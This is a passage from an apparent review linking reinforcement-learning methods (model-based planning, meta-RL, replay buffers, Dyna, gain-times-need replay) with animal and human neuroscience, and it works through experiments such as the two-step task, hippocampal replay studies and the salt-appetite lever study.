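The rats that stopped pressing a lever after the pellets had made them sick passed a test called outcome devaluation. But with only one lever and one food, they might have pressed less because they felt worse in general. A later design rules this out. Rats learn that pressing a lever brings pellets and pulling a chain brings sugar water. The experimenter then devalues one food, by pairing it with sickness or letting the rats eat their fill of it, and makes both actions available but delivers no food. The rats mostly avoid the action that used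 to bring the devalued food.

If pellets and sugar water are equally good, a value-equivalent model may merge them, and then it can't lower the value of one alone. The rats must have stored which food each action brings. This requires much less than a full reconstruction, since the model needs the food's identity but not what the chain looks like. Even a learner without a world model could pass the test if it kept a separate value for each kind of food, as the reward-bases scheme does.

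Lesion studies give mixed evidence about where the brain stores this knowledge. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found in 1998 that rats with damage to the prelimbic area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, still learned to work for food but ignored devaluation. Sean Ostlund and Balleine reported in 2005 that the same damage did not have this effect when it came after training. The prelimbic cortex therefore seems necessary for learning which action brings which food, but the lasting record may be stored elsewhere, possibly in the dorsomedial striatum.

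### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one informative test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests for planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a red screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on 30%, and the odds are reversed for B. On the second screen the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

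The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that both screens start with a value of 0.5, and that someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. With α = 0.5, the value of blue rises to 0.75. In a simple model-free learner, the win strengthens A, the action that came before it. A model-based learner works out what each symbol leads to:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

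It therefore switches to B, the better route to blue. Over many trials the two strategies leave different patterns:

| Last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 participants' choices fell between what purely model-free and purely model-based learning would predict. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which the standard account treats as model-free, also reflected both kinds of value.

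Later work has questioned both halves of this result. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a learner without a model can imitate planning. If it includes the last outcome in its description of the current state, it can learn a habit such as "after a win on blue, choose B". This matters most for animals, which train on the task for weeks. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) found that people given a clearer explanation of the task made almost entirely model-based choices. In simulations, a planner with a mistaken idea of the rules could look like a mixture of the two strategies, so the apparent habit may have come from misunderstanding the task.

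The task tests whether people look ahead, but even a clean result would reveal little about how much detail their model contains. Red and blue usually differ in value, so a value-equivalent model has to distinguish them and could produce the planner's pattern just as well as a reconstructive model could.

### A prefrontal cortex that learns to learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed a different mapping, in which planning-like choices need no separately trained world model. They treat the prefrontal cortex, with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, as a recurrent network, meaning one whose activity feeds back into itself and so can carry information from one moment to the next. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the last reward. Learning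 then happens at two speeds:

1. Over many related tasks, a dopamine-like prediction error slowly adjusts the network's connections.
2. Within a new task, the connections can stay fixed. The network's changing activity keeps track of what has happened and adapts the choices.

Suppose the office worker's firm sends her to a new town every week, and each town has one good lunch place and one bad one. Over many weeks, dopamine trains the connections to carry out a rule: go back if Monday's lunch was good, and otherwise try the other place. In the next town, she needs only one meal to find out where to eat. Her neural activity holds what she learned on Monday, without any change to the connections.

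After training on a version of the two-step task, the simulated network made choices in the model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. The network also reproduced a classic experiment in which monkeys, after practicing on hundreds of pairs of objects, needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object hid food.

The proposal weakens the argument from latent learning. A network trained on many mazes where food appeared late would get more reward if it remembered each layout before the food arrived. Reward over a lifetime, or over evolution, could then produce learning that looks independent of reward on any given day. However, Wang and colleagues trained their network on families of very similar tasks, using backpropagation through time, which has no known equivalent in the brain. Much of the evidence for their proposal comes from simulations that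 reproduce earlier findings.

Bein and Niv (2025), in *Schemas, reinforcement learning and the medial prefrontal cortex*, also apply reinforcement learning to knowledge held in the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that its principles, including learning from prediction errors, govern how people acquire schemas, such as knowledge of how a restaurant dinner usually goes. Such a schema includes the order of events as well as their value.

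### Prediction errors in the cortex

If the cortex learns to predict events for their own sake, it should produce errors when a prediction fails, even when no reward is at stake. The simplest such error is the state prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. In the two-step task, a learned model would produce an error of 0.3 after a usual transition and 0.7 after a rare one, whether or not a win followed. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that activity in the posterior parietal cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracks these errors, while activity in the ventral striatum tracks reward prediction errors.

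Sensory areas show something similar. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012), in *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse*, had mice run through a virtual corridor that moved at their running speed. When the picture briefly froze, some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly. They responded much less when the mice saw the same images but their running did not control them. This looks like the prediction error of a world model that takes the animal's actions into account. But Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, argue that such neurons may respond best to certain combinations of visual motion and running, which would not involve prediction.

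The orbitofrontal cortex seems to hold a more selective description. In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016) showed people a face and a house superimposed and asked them to judge the age of one of the two. The rule for when to switch between faces and houses depended on the previous trial, so people could not tell what to do from the pictures alone. The researchers could decode the missing facts about the previous trial from orbitofrontal activity.

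A value-equivalent model would need the same facts, so this result does not favour either kind of model. Costa and colleagues' experiment with neutral sounds is more informative because it suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex also uses links between events that had no value when the animal learned the links.

### Comparing deep agents with brain scans

Researchers can also test which artificial network's internal activity best predicts brain activity. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played *Pong*, *Enduro* (a driving game) and *Space Invaders*. The researchers then fed the same screens to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns the values of actions directly from images and has no world model. They used the activity of the DQN's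 hidden layers to predict the signal at each point in the brain.

The most useful comparison was with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reproduce it. In five of the six people, the DQN predicted brain activity better than the autoencoder and every other control did, with the clearest advantage in the posterior parietal cortex. Each network also explained some activity that the other did not, so brain activity reflected visual information about the game that the DQN missed or represented differently.

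Cross and colleagues then looked for regions that filter out irrelevant detail. In *Enduro*, day turns into night and the weather changes, which alters the colours but not how one should drive. For each feature detector in the DQN, they measured how much information it carried about the weather and how well it predicted each brain region. The early visual areas corresponded more to detectors that carried this information, and the posterior parietal cortex to those that carried little of it. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a related match in mice. As the animals learned a task, their posterior parietal cortex came to resemble the value and policy representations of an agent trained on the same task.

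These results suggest that the answer depends on the region, with early visual areas keeping more detail and later areas representing information more selectively. But the DQN and the autoencoder represent the present and don't predict the next state, so the comparison is only an indirect test of whether the cortex learns a model more like MuZero's or Dreamer's.

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) used an agent whose world model consists of rules. The agent infers a theory of each game: what kinds of object it contains and what happens when they touch, such as that a green square disappears when the player reaches it. They found signs of the current theory in the prefrontal cortex of people learning such games. When the theory changed, activity rose in prefrontal and visual areas, and information seemed to flow from the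 prefrontal areas to the visual ones. Such a theory predicts how objects interact, which is much more than reward alone but much less than a ful image.

A direct test of a MuZero-type agent came in 2026. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, compared several systems with 32 people who had learned these games in a scanner. The systems included EfficientZeroV2, a successor of MuZero; DDQN, a variant of the DQN; EMPA, the rule-learning agent; and eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in text before answering. The first column of numbers gives the distance between each system's number of steps to a first win and people's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 would be a perfect match:

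| Learner | Distance from people | Median steps to win a level again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZeroV2 | 3.22 | 40 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |

EfficientZeroV2 played levels efficiently once it had learned them, but it needed orders of magnitude more experience than people to learn them. It also predicted brain activity poorly. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was below 0.015, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the best reasoning models. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the measured signal, which is noisy.

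This is weak evidence against MuZero's training objective. The reasoning models had learned from vast amounts of text, while EfficientZeroV2 learned each game from scratch, and an untrained reasoning model predicted brain activity about as well as the reinforcement-learning agents did. EfficientZeroV2 also learns to predict its own next hidden state, so it isn't a pure case of value equivalence. The scans also didn't test planning, because the reasoning models only read descriptions of the human players' games. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models' match to brain activity reflects how they represent the current situation.

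### Between reconstruction and value

Latent learning and devaluation suggest that the cortex keeps more than what affects current rewards, though the parietal results suggest that it doesn't keep everything. It may fall between these extremes by learning to predict its own next internal state as well as reward, much as the agent in *Dreamer-CDP* does.

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, tested the idea against recordings from animals. Their agent has an encoder, which they compare to the visual cortex, a network for action values, which they compare to the striatum, and a predictor, which they compare to the hippocampus. Training reduces the sum of three losses:

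loss = value error + error in predicting the next hidden state + penalty for similar hidden states

The last term pushes apart the hidden states of randomly chosen moments, so the encoder can't make prediction trivial by giving every moment the same hidden state. In the food hall, it would also tend to keep the hidden states of the two rooms separate.

The agent's encoder reproduced changes seen in two experiments on the visual cortex. In the first, monkeys watched sequences in which an image that a neuron preferred became linked in time with one that it did not, and the neuron's preference for the first image gradually weakened. Units in the encoder changed in the same way, but only when the agent had the predictive loss. In the second experiment, neurons in the mouse visual cortex became better at telling two corridors apart, and slightly more of them preferred the rewarded corridor. The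 encoder showed this bias too. Prediction explains the first change and value learning explains the second, so a model needs both to reproduce the two results.

With prediction, the agent also needed fewer training steps to find a hidden reward in a small grid, and it could use a smaller hidden state. When the reward moved, the agent relearned faster if its encoder had been trained to predict further ahead. The advantage disappeared when movements had random results, and prediction hurt performance when the researchers scrambled the connections between places, because the encoder had adapted to the old layout.

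In this agent, the encoder learns from the errors of a separate predictor, so the visual cortex could acquire predictive features even if the hippocampus did the predicting. The simulations used small grids, and Fang and Stachenfeld did not compare the predictive loss with an image-reconstruction loss, which might have produced the same changes.

The theory of value equivalence gives a further reason to expect a middle position, because the more reward functions a model has to serve, the fewer differences it can ignore. An animal that is hungry one day and thirsty the next needs a model that works for both, and it can't know in advance everything that will matter later. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) argue in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* that a leaner description, which predicts future rewards, carries over to new tasks. But such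 a description can still treat rooms that bring identical rewards as one state, so the problem with the noodles would return.

### Experiments that could decide

The three kinds of model differ most in how they treat details that don't affect reward. Suppose that mice run along a corridor to find water while coloured lights change in a fixed order and a pattern on the wall flickers at random:

| Detail | Value only | Next hidden state and value | Full reconstruction |
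|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the water | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Lights in a fixed order | Can drop | Tends to keep | Keeps |
| Random flicker | Can drop | Can drop | Keeps |

Finding signals from the lights or the flicker in the visual cortex would prove little, because the eyes send them there whatever the animal has learned. For the lights, a better test is to record just before each change. Activity that already resembles the next colour would show that the cortex predicts something irrelevant to reward. The experimenter could then make one colour signal water. Mice that had seen the colours in a fixed order should learn to use the lights faster than mice that had seen them in random order. For the flicker, the experimenter could check whether areas beyond the early visual cortex still carry the exact pattern a moment after it has gone. If they don't, full reconstruction is less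 likely in those areas.

Comparisons with artificial agents would also be more informative if the agents differed only in their objective. Researchers could train the same network three times on the same games: once to predict reward and value, once to predict those and its own next hidden state, and once to reproduce the screen. They could compare these networks and an untrained copy with each brain region. Based on the results of Cross and colleagues, the network trained to reproduce the screen should match early visual areas best, and the one trained on reward and value should be a better match for the parietal cortex.

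## Hippocampal replay, experience replay and Dyna

Tolman and Honzik's rats learned a maze without food, but once food appeared, they still had to connect it to the earlier junctions. An animal could do this by going back over its route in memory. The hippocampus produces brief bursts of activity, called replay, that look like such a review. Engineers give artificial agents forms of replay too, and neuroscientists have used these methods to explain what the hippocampus is doing.

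### Place cells and sharp-wave ripples

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. Researchers who record many of these cells at once can use the firing alone to work out where the rat is.

When the rat stops or falls asleep, some of the same cells fire again in sequence, as if the rat were moving along the track. Running the route takes seconds, but a replay lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*. Researchers first found replay in sleep and later in waking animals. It usually occurs during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts in which the hippocampus's electrical activity oscillates 150 to 250 times a second.

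Replay can run forwards or backwards. In 2007 Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki reported that 841 of 887 forward replays took place at the start of a track, before the rat ran, while 395 of 464 reverse replays took place at the other end, after the run.

Replay can differ from experience. For example, rats also replay shortcuts they have never taken and places they have seen but could not reach. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) found in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* that human participants replayed new objects in an order they had inferred from a rule, although the objects had appeared in a scrambled order. After a reward, this replay reversed direction.

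### Replay buffers, prioritized replay and Dyna

The simplest artificial version is a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state from each past step. The agent trains on steps drawn at random from the buffer, so it can learn from the same experience many times. DQN, the Atari agent that Cross and colleagues compared with brain scans, learns this way.

Drawing experiences at random also breaks the correlation between successive training examples. Suppose a critic uses a single number to estimate the value of both a noodle lunch, worth 10, and a bakery lunch, worth 4. The best compromise is 7. If the critic starts there and trains on five noodle lunches in a row with α = 0.5, its estimate rises to 9.9, far too high for the bakery. If it trains on equal numbers of both together, the errors of +3 and −3 cancel and the estimate stays at 7. A neural network has many more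 numbers to adjust, but different states share them, so a long run of similar examples can make its estimates for other states less accurate.

Prioritized replay draws some entries more often than others. In its simplest form, the chance of drawing an entry is proportional to the absolute value of its last TD error. If three entries have errors of 0, +1 and −9, their chances are 0%, 10% and 90%. Practical versions give every entry some chance, because an old error may no longer be accurate.

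Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, uses a world model to produce the extra lessons:

1. The agent takes a real action and uses the result to update the value of that action.
2. It uses the same result to update its world model.
3. It picks a state and an action, predicts the outcome with the model, and updates the action's value as if the outcome had really happened. It repeats this several times before the next real action.

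Real and simulated steps use the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Dyna and a replay buffer may train on identical steps if the world doesn't change and each action always has the same result. They differ when the agent's knowledge changes. In the flooded-kitchen example, if the office worker replays a buffer full of successful lunches, she keeps learning that noodles are worth 10. With Dyna, she can change her model as soon as she hears the news. Three simulated updates with α = 1, first at the counter, then the street, then the door, remove the expected reward from the whole route without a wasted trip.

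### Gain times need

Neither random drawing nor the size of an error tells an agent which memory would help it most. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for choosing. As *Exploring replay* describes it, the rule combines Dyna with prioritized sweeping, an older method that starts from a surprise and updates the states that lead to it. The value of replaying a step is the extra future reward that the agent can expect as a result:

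value of replay = gain × need

Gain measures how much better the agent will choose in that state after the update:

gain = Σ (new probability of each action − old probability) × updated Q of that action

Need is the number of future visits the agent expects to make to that state, with later visits discounted:

need = P(there now) + γP(there in 1 step) + γ²P(there in 2 steps) + …

Replaying a step has no value if the update would not change the agent's choice (zero gain) or if the agent will never visit the updated state again (zero need).

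In a simple example, a rat runs along a track with three places, A, B and C, and food worth 10 just beyond C. At each place the rat can go on or give up, and giving up ends the run with no reward. All values start at zero, so the rat chooses at random. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 1, as in Mattar and Daw. The rat happens to reach the food, and this real experience raises the value of going on at C from 0 to 10.

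The next run will start from A. The rat is certain to be at A, so its need is 1. The need for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the rat still has only a 50% chance of going on from A. For simplicity, the calculation counts visits on the next run only and assumes that the rat always picks the better action once one is better:

| Replay to choose | Step | Value after update | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
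|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First | B to C | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| First | C to food | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second | A to B | 8.1 | 4.05 | 1 | 4.05 |
| Second | B to C | 9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second | C to food | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Replaying A first would teach the rat nothing, because B still has no value. Replaying B raises the rat's chance of continuing from 50% to 100%, for a gain of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Replaying A becomes useful only after that, so the sequence runs backwards from the food.

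Forward replay depends more on need. After many runs the rat always continues along the track, so at the start the needs are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The rat has little left to learn, but Mattar and Daw gave every step a tiny minimum gain in case the world has changed. They also let a forward sequence grow. Each added step updates all the earlier ones, and the model multiplies the sum of the gains from these updates by the need for the newest place.

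With a minimum gain of 0.1, replaying A is worth 0.1, more than B at 0.09 or C at 0.081. Adding B is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, more than repeating A, and adding C is worth 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.243, so the sequence runs forwards from the rat towards the food. Mattar and Daw used a minimum of only 10⁻¹⁰, but any positive minimum gives the same order if it is the same for every step. On a perfectly learned track, this explanation of forward replay assumes that a little uncertainty always remains.

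### Why bad news can matter less than good news

The rule differs from prioritized replay in how it treats errors that have no effect on choice. Suppose the office worker values noodles at 10 and a sandwich at 6, and always picks the better lunch:

| News | Size of error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Noodles fall to 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Noodles fall to 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sandwich rises to 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Sandwich rises to 14 | 8 | 4 |

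In a 2016 study, Ellen Ambrose and colleagues found a related asymmetry in rats. Reverse replay became more frequent when the reward at one end of a track grew fourfold and less frequent when the reward disappeared, while forward replay hardly changed. If replay depended on the size of the prediction error, it would have increased in both cases. In Mattar and Daw's simulations, a missing reward produced little replay because the agent had no better option than running the track. A larger reward increased replay because the agent sometimes chose at random, and a higher value made it choose the good action more reliably.

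A rat can avoid a shock by staying away from the place where it happens. In a 2017 experiment, rats replayed the path to a place where they had received a shock, and then did not go there. This is a kind of planning, although it results in a decision not to move.

The theory reproduced these and other patterns without fitting its parameters to the data. But most of the experiments predate the theory, so they support it less than successful predictions would have. The brain also can't calculate gain the way the model does, because that would require knowing what an update would change before deciding whether to make it.

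*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) proposed a rule that needs less computation than Mattar and Daw's. It favours experiences that are strong and similar to the one just replayed, and it temporarily suppresses those already used. According to Neuroscience News, agents trained this way did far better than agents with random replay and nearly as well as those using Mattar and Daw's rule. Useful replay sequences therefore don't prove that the brain calculates gain or need.

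### Interrupting the ripples

*Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues, 2012) tested whether waking replay affects behaviour by interrupting ripples while rats learned a W-shaped track. The rats had to visit the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. Returning to the centre from an outer arm requires only a fixed rule. Choosing the next outer arm is harder because the rat has to remember which one it visited last and go to the other.

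When the equipment detected a ripple, an electrical pulse ended it within 25 milliseconds of its start and silenced the cells for about a tenth of a second. Six rats had their ripples interrupted this way. Four control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, after the ripple had ended, and four more received no pulses.

Over eight days, the rats with interrupted ripples learned the harder choice more slowly than any of the eight controls, and still made more errors at the end. They learned to return to the centre as well as the controls did. Their place cells were also as stable, and replay during rest between sessions seemed normal. This is good evidence that activity during waking ripples helps with some choices that depend on memory. The experiment doesn't show how this activity helps, because the pulses removed both forward and reverse replay. Mattar and Daw's published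 model could not simulate this task without changes, because the right choice in the centre depends on both where the rat is and where it has just been.

Other experiments that interrupted ripples or the activity after them have given mixed results. Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, trained rabbits on a form of eyeblink conditioning that requires the hippocampus. The rabbits learned particularly poorly when a bright light followed their ripples. The light left the ripple intact but changed the activity after it. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found no such effect in rats that repeatedly had to learn new locations. Waking ripples may matter more for using a recent memory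 to choose between maze arms than for remembering where something is.

### Past goals or the next choice

If waking replay is for planning the next move, its content should relate to that move. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*. Four rats searched an eight-arm maze for the arm that gave a large reward. After that arm had given 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved without warning to another arm. Before each choice, a rat had to wait at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to replay its options.

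Between 35% and 47% of each rat's ripples represented a part of the maze away from the rat. But replaying an arm did not change how likely the rat was to choose it next. The rats mostly replayed arms that had reliably given rewards, even after the rewards had stopped, and arms they had not visited recently.

These results are evidence against replay as a plan for the next choice, at least in a task the rats already knew well. They are weaker evidence against Dyna, which can update values long before the agent needs them. Any arm might become the goal again, so the need term in Mattar and Daw's rule could still be above zero for an old goal. But the rule could explain the preference for neglected arms only if those arms also had enough gain left, perhaps because the rat had become less certain about them.

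Other experiments have found a closer link with upcoming behaviour. *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch* (Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry, 2017) found that replay just before or after a run favoured the current route, and that this task-focused replay predicted how accurately rats chose. The preference disappeared during longer pauses. But *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that most replay took place at the main reward site, with very little at the points where rats chose between a safe arm and one with shocks.

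*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of replay in people, at different times. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed a path more if they had visited it less in the recent past. Gillespie and colleagues' rats may therefore have shown only one of replay's functions.

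### Learning about paths not taken

*Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning* (Liu, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct human test of gain and need. People first learned six sequences of images, two from each of three starting images, with each sequence ending in one of two final images. They then learned which final image brought a reward, using only the two sequences from one starting image. The experiment tested whether they would also change their choices among the other four sequences.

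Simple TD learning would update only the sequence that the person had followed, but a learner with a world model can work backwards from the rewarded ending to every sequence that leads there. Liu and colleagues looked for this process using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's weak magnetic fields. After a reward, they found backward replay of the other sequences, with about 160 milliseconds between one image and the next. People with stronger evidence of this replay learned the values of the actions in those sequences more efficiently. Both the replay and the learning were stronger for experiences that would be more useful in later choices, as the rule predicts.

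This supports Dyna better than the animal recordings do, because the task separates direct learning from learning about paths not taken. But the evidence is still correlational, because nobody blocked the replay. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used another task, in which people had to combine separate experiences to choose better, and found signs that their brains reactivated the earlier experience during rest. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is too slow to show the order of events within a replay.

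### Planning without changing stored values

In Dyna, each simulated step changes a stored value. A brain would have to do this by changing the connections between neurons, and it is unclear whether it could do so fast enough to guide a choice a moment later. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) avoid this problem in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* by extending Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex, in which changes in activity can adapt choices while the connections stay fixed.

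At each moment, their network can either move or use its own policy and world model to imagine a sequence of up to eight moves. A move takes 400 milliseconds, while imagining a whole sequence takes only 120. The network then receives the imagined moves as an extra input, along with whether they reached the goal. It becomes more likely to make the first imagined move if the sequence reached the goal, and less likely if it did not.

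Jensen and colleagues compared the network with 94 people who searched small mazes for a hidden reward and then returned to it from different starting points. The network simulated moves more often in situations where people thought for longer, such as far from the goal. The correlation was modest, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after allowing for distance to the goal. The network had to learn when simulating moves was worth the time, whereas MuZero runs a set number of simulations before every move.

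The researchers also reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze whose barriers and main goal changed between sessions. The rats' replays tended to avoid the barriers and reach the goal. A rat was more likely to set off in the direction of a replay if that replay reached the goal. When a rat produced several replays without moving, later ones were more likely to reach the goal, although the evidence for this was clear only by the third replay.

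These results seem to conflict with those of Gillespie and colleagues, but the changing barriers may have given the rats more reason to plan. The recordings can't show that a replay changed the rat's choice. A rat that already intended to go towards the goal might both replay the route there and follow it. And if rats tend to stop after a successful replay, the remaining sequences could appear to improve even if no replay had changed the plan.

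### Replay for storage

The older explanation of replay is consolidation, in which the hippocampus learns an event quickly and then reactivates it so that the cortex can store it for the long term. On this account, replay preserves the memory whether or not it affects any upcoming choice.

Experiments on rest after training support this account. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that rats performed worse on a spatial memory task when experimenters eliminated ripples after training. Waking replay may also work together with sleep replay by marking which experiences to keep. In mice, *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* found that the blocks of trials that appeared most often in waking ripples continued to appear in ripples during later sleep.

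Consolidation explains why an animal would replay places it has neglected, since those memories may be the most likely to fade. *The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replaying experiences in new combinations may both protect old knowledge and train a model for future behaviour. Artificial networks also benefit from mixing old examples with new ones, so the replay buffer is a counterpart to consolidation.

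The memory model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* can reproduce the main result of Liu and colleagues without calculating gain or need. It stores each item with the context in which it appeared, and stores rewarded items more strongly. Reactivating a rewarded item's context then brings back other items linked to it. After a simulated rest, the model favoured the sequences that led to the rewarded ending, as people did.

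Both accounts can be partly right, because a replay that strengthens a memory could also update a value. In their review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) find support for both memory maintenance and decision making. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, raises the possibility that some replay is only a by-product of how groups of cells were already connected.

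### Which artificial method comes closest

A replay buffer, Dyna and Dreamer each match some features of replay:

| Feature of hippocampal replay | Random buffer | Dyna with gain × need | Dreamer's imagined sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a path step by step | No | Often | Yes |
| Runs backwards after a reward | No | Yes | No |
| Joins separate experiences into a new path | No | Yes | Yes |
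| Favours rewarded places | No | Yes | If the policy leads there |
| Favours places not visited recently | No | Only if gain and need remain | No |

Random sampling resembles hippocampal replay the least, even though it gave experience replay its name. It reuses old experience, as consolidation does, but it draws each sample independently, whereas hippocampal replay runs in ordered sequences and repeats some experiences more than others.

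Dreamer comes closer to forward replay because its imagined sequences follow its own policy step by step. But these sequences start from stored states, while waking replay often starts from the animal's current location. They also run only forwards, so Dreamer has no counterpart to the reverse replay that follows a reward.

Dyna is the closest match to hippocampal replay overall, provided that something like gain and need determines which steps are replayed. It can learn from forward, reverse and newly combined sequences with a single rule, and store the results for a later choice. Jensen and colleagues' model may better describe replay that guides an immediate choice, since it doesn't have to store new values first.

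Researchers have not yet shown that a particular replay changes a particular value. In recordings, hippocampal replay coincides with activity in the ventral striatum and the VTA, so the signal could reach the circuits that learn values. A stronger test would be to interrupt only the replays of one arm of a maze, then check whether the striatum's value signals and the rat's later choices change for that arm alone. Dyna predicts that both would lack an update that the other arms receive. If the rat only forgot the arm more quickly, the result would favour consolidation instead.

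## The salt experiment: reward computed from learned predictions

An agent that learns from imagined experience needs a reward for every imagined outcome. MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict these rewards from rewards they have already received. An animal in a new bodily state has no past rewards from that state to learn from, but rats can still value a taste correctly before they have tasted anything in that state.

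### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a cage. Soon after the first lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rat did, so it gained nothing by touching a lever.

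The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe sodium loss. The rats had never been short of sodium before, but by the next day they had a strong appetite for salt.

The researchers then showed the rats the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good.

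The rats didn't taste the strong salt again until later that day, when they showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. These tastings didn't make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. But that would not explain why the salt lever became attractive but the third lever did not.

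### Why a stored value gives the wrong answer

Suppose that strong salt is worth −10 to a rat with normal sodium and +8 to a depleted one. After training, a TD learner that stores a single value for the salt lever holds −10. With α = 0.5, the test day changes that value as follows:

| Event | Reward | Error, δ | Stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | | −10 |
| Lever alone, first time | 0 | +10 | −5 |
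| Lever alone, second time | 0 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Lever alone, tenth time | 0 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Lever followed by salt, first time | +8 | +8.01 | +4 |

Showing the lever alone can only raise its value towards zero, however often it is repeated. The value becomes positive when the learner tastes the salt, but the rats approached the lever before that. The stored value also makes the wrong prediction after the rats recover. Nothing unpleasant has followed the lever since the test, so its value should still be positive, but the rats went back to liking it less.

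A learner that predicts the taste, and then weighs that taste by its current need, gets all three levers right:

| Lever | Predicted taste | Value with normal sodium | Value when depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Strong salt | −10 | +8 |
| Sugar | Sweet | +8 | +8 |
| Third lever | None | 0 | 0 |

The rat needs only a small world model that links each lever to a taste. A reward-bases learner could also do this if it stored the expected amount of salt and could weight it positively or negatively. The +8 is harder to explain, because every memory the rat has of strong salt is unpleasant, so a model that stored how good each taste had been would still give −10.

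### Model-based Pavlovian valuation

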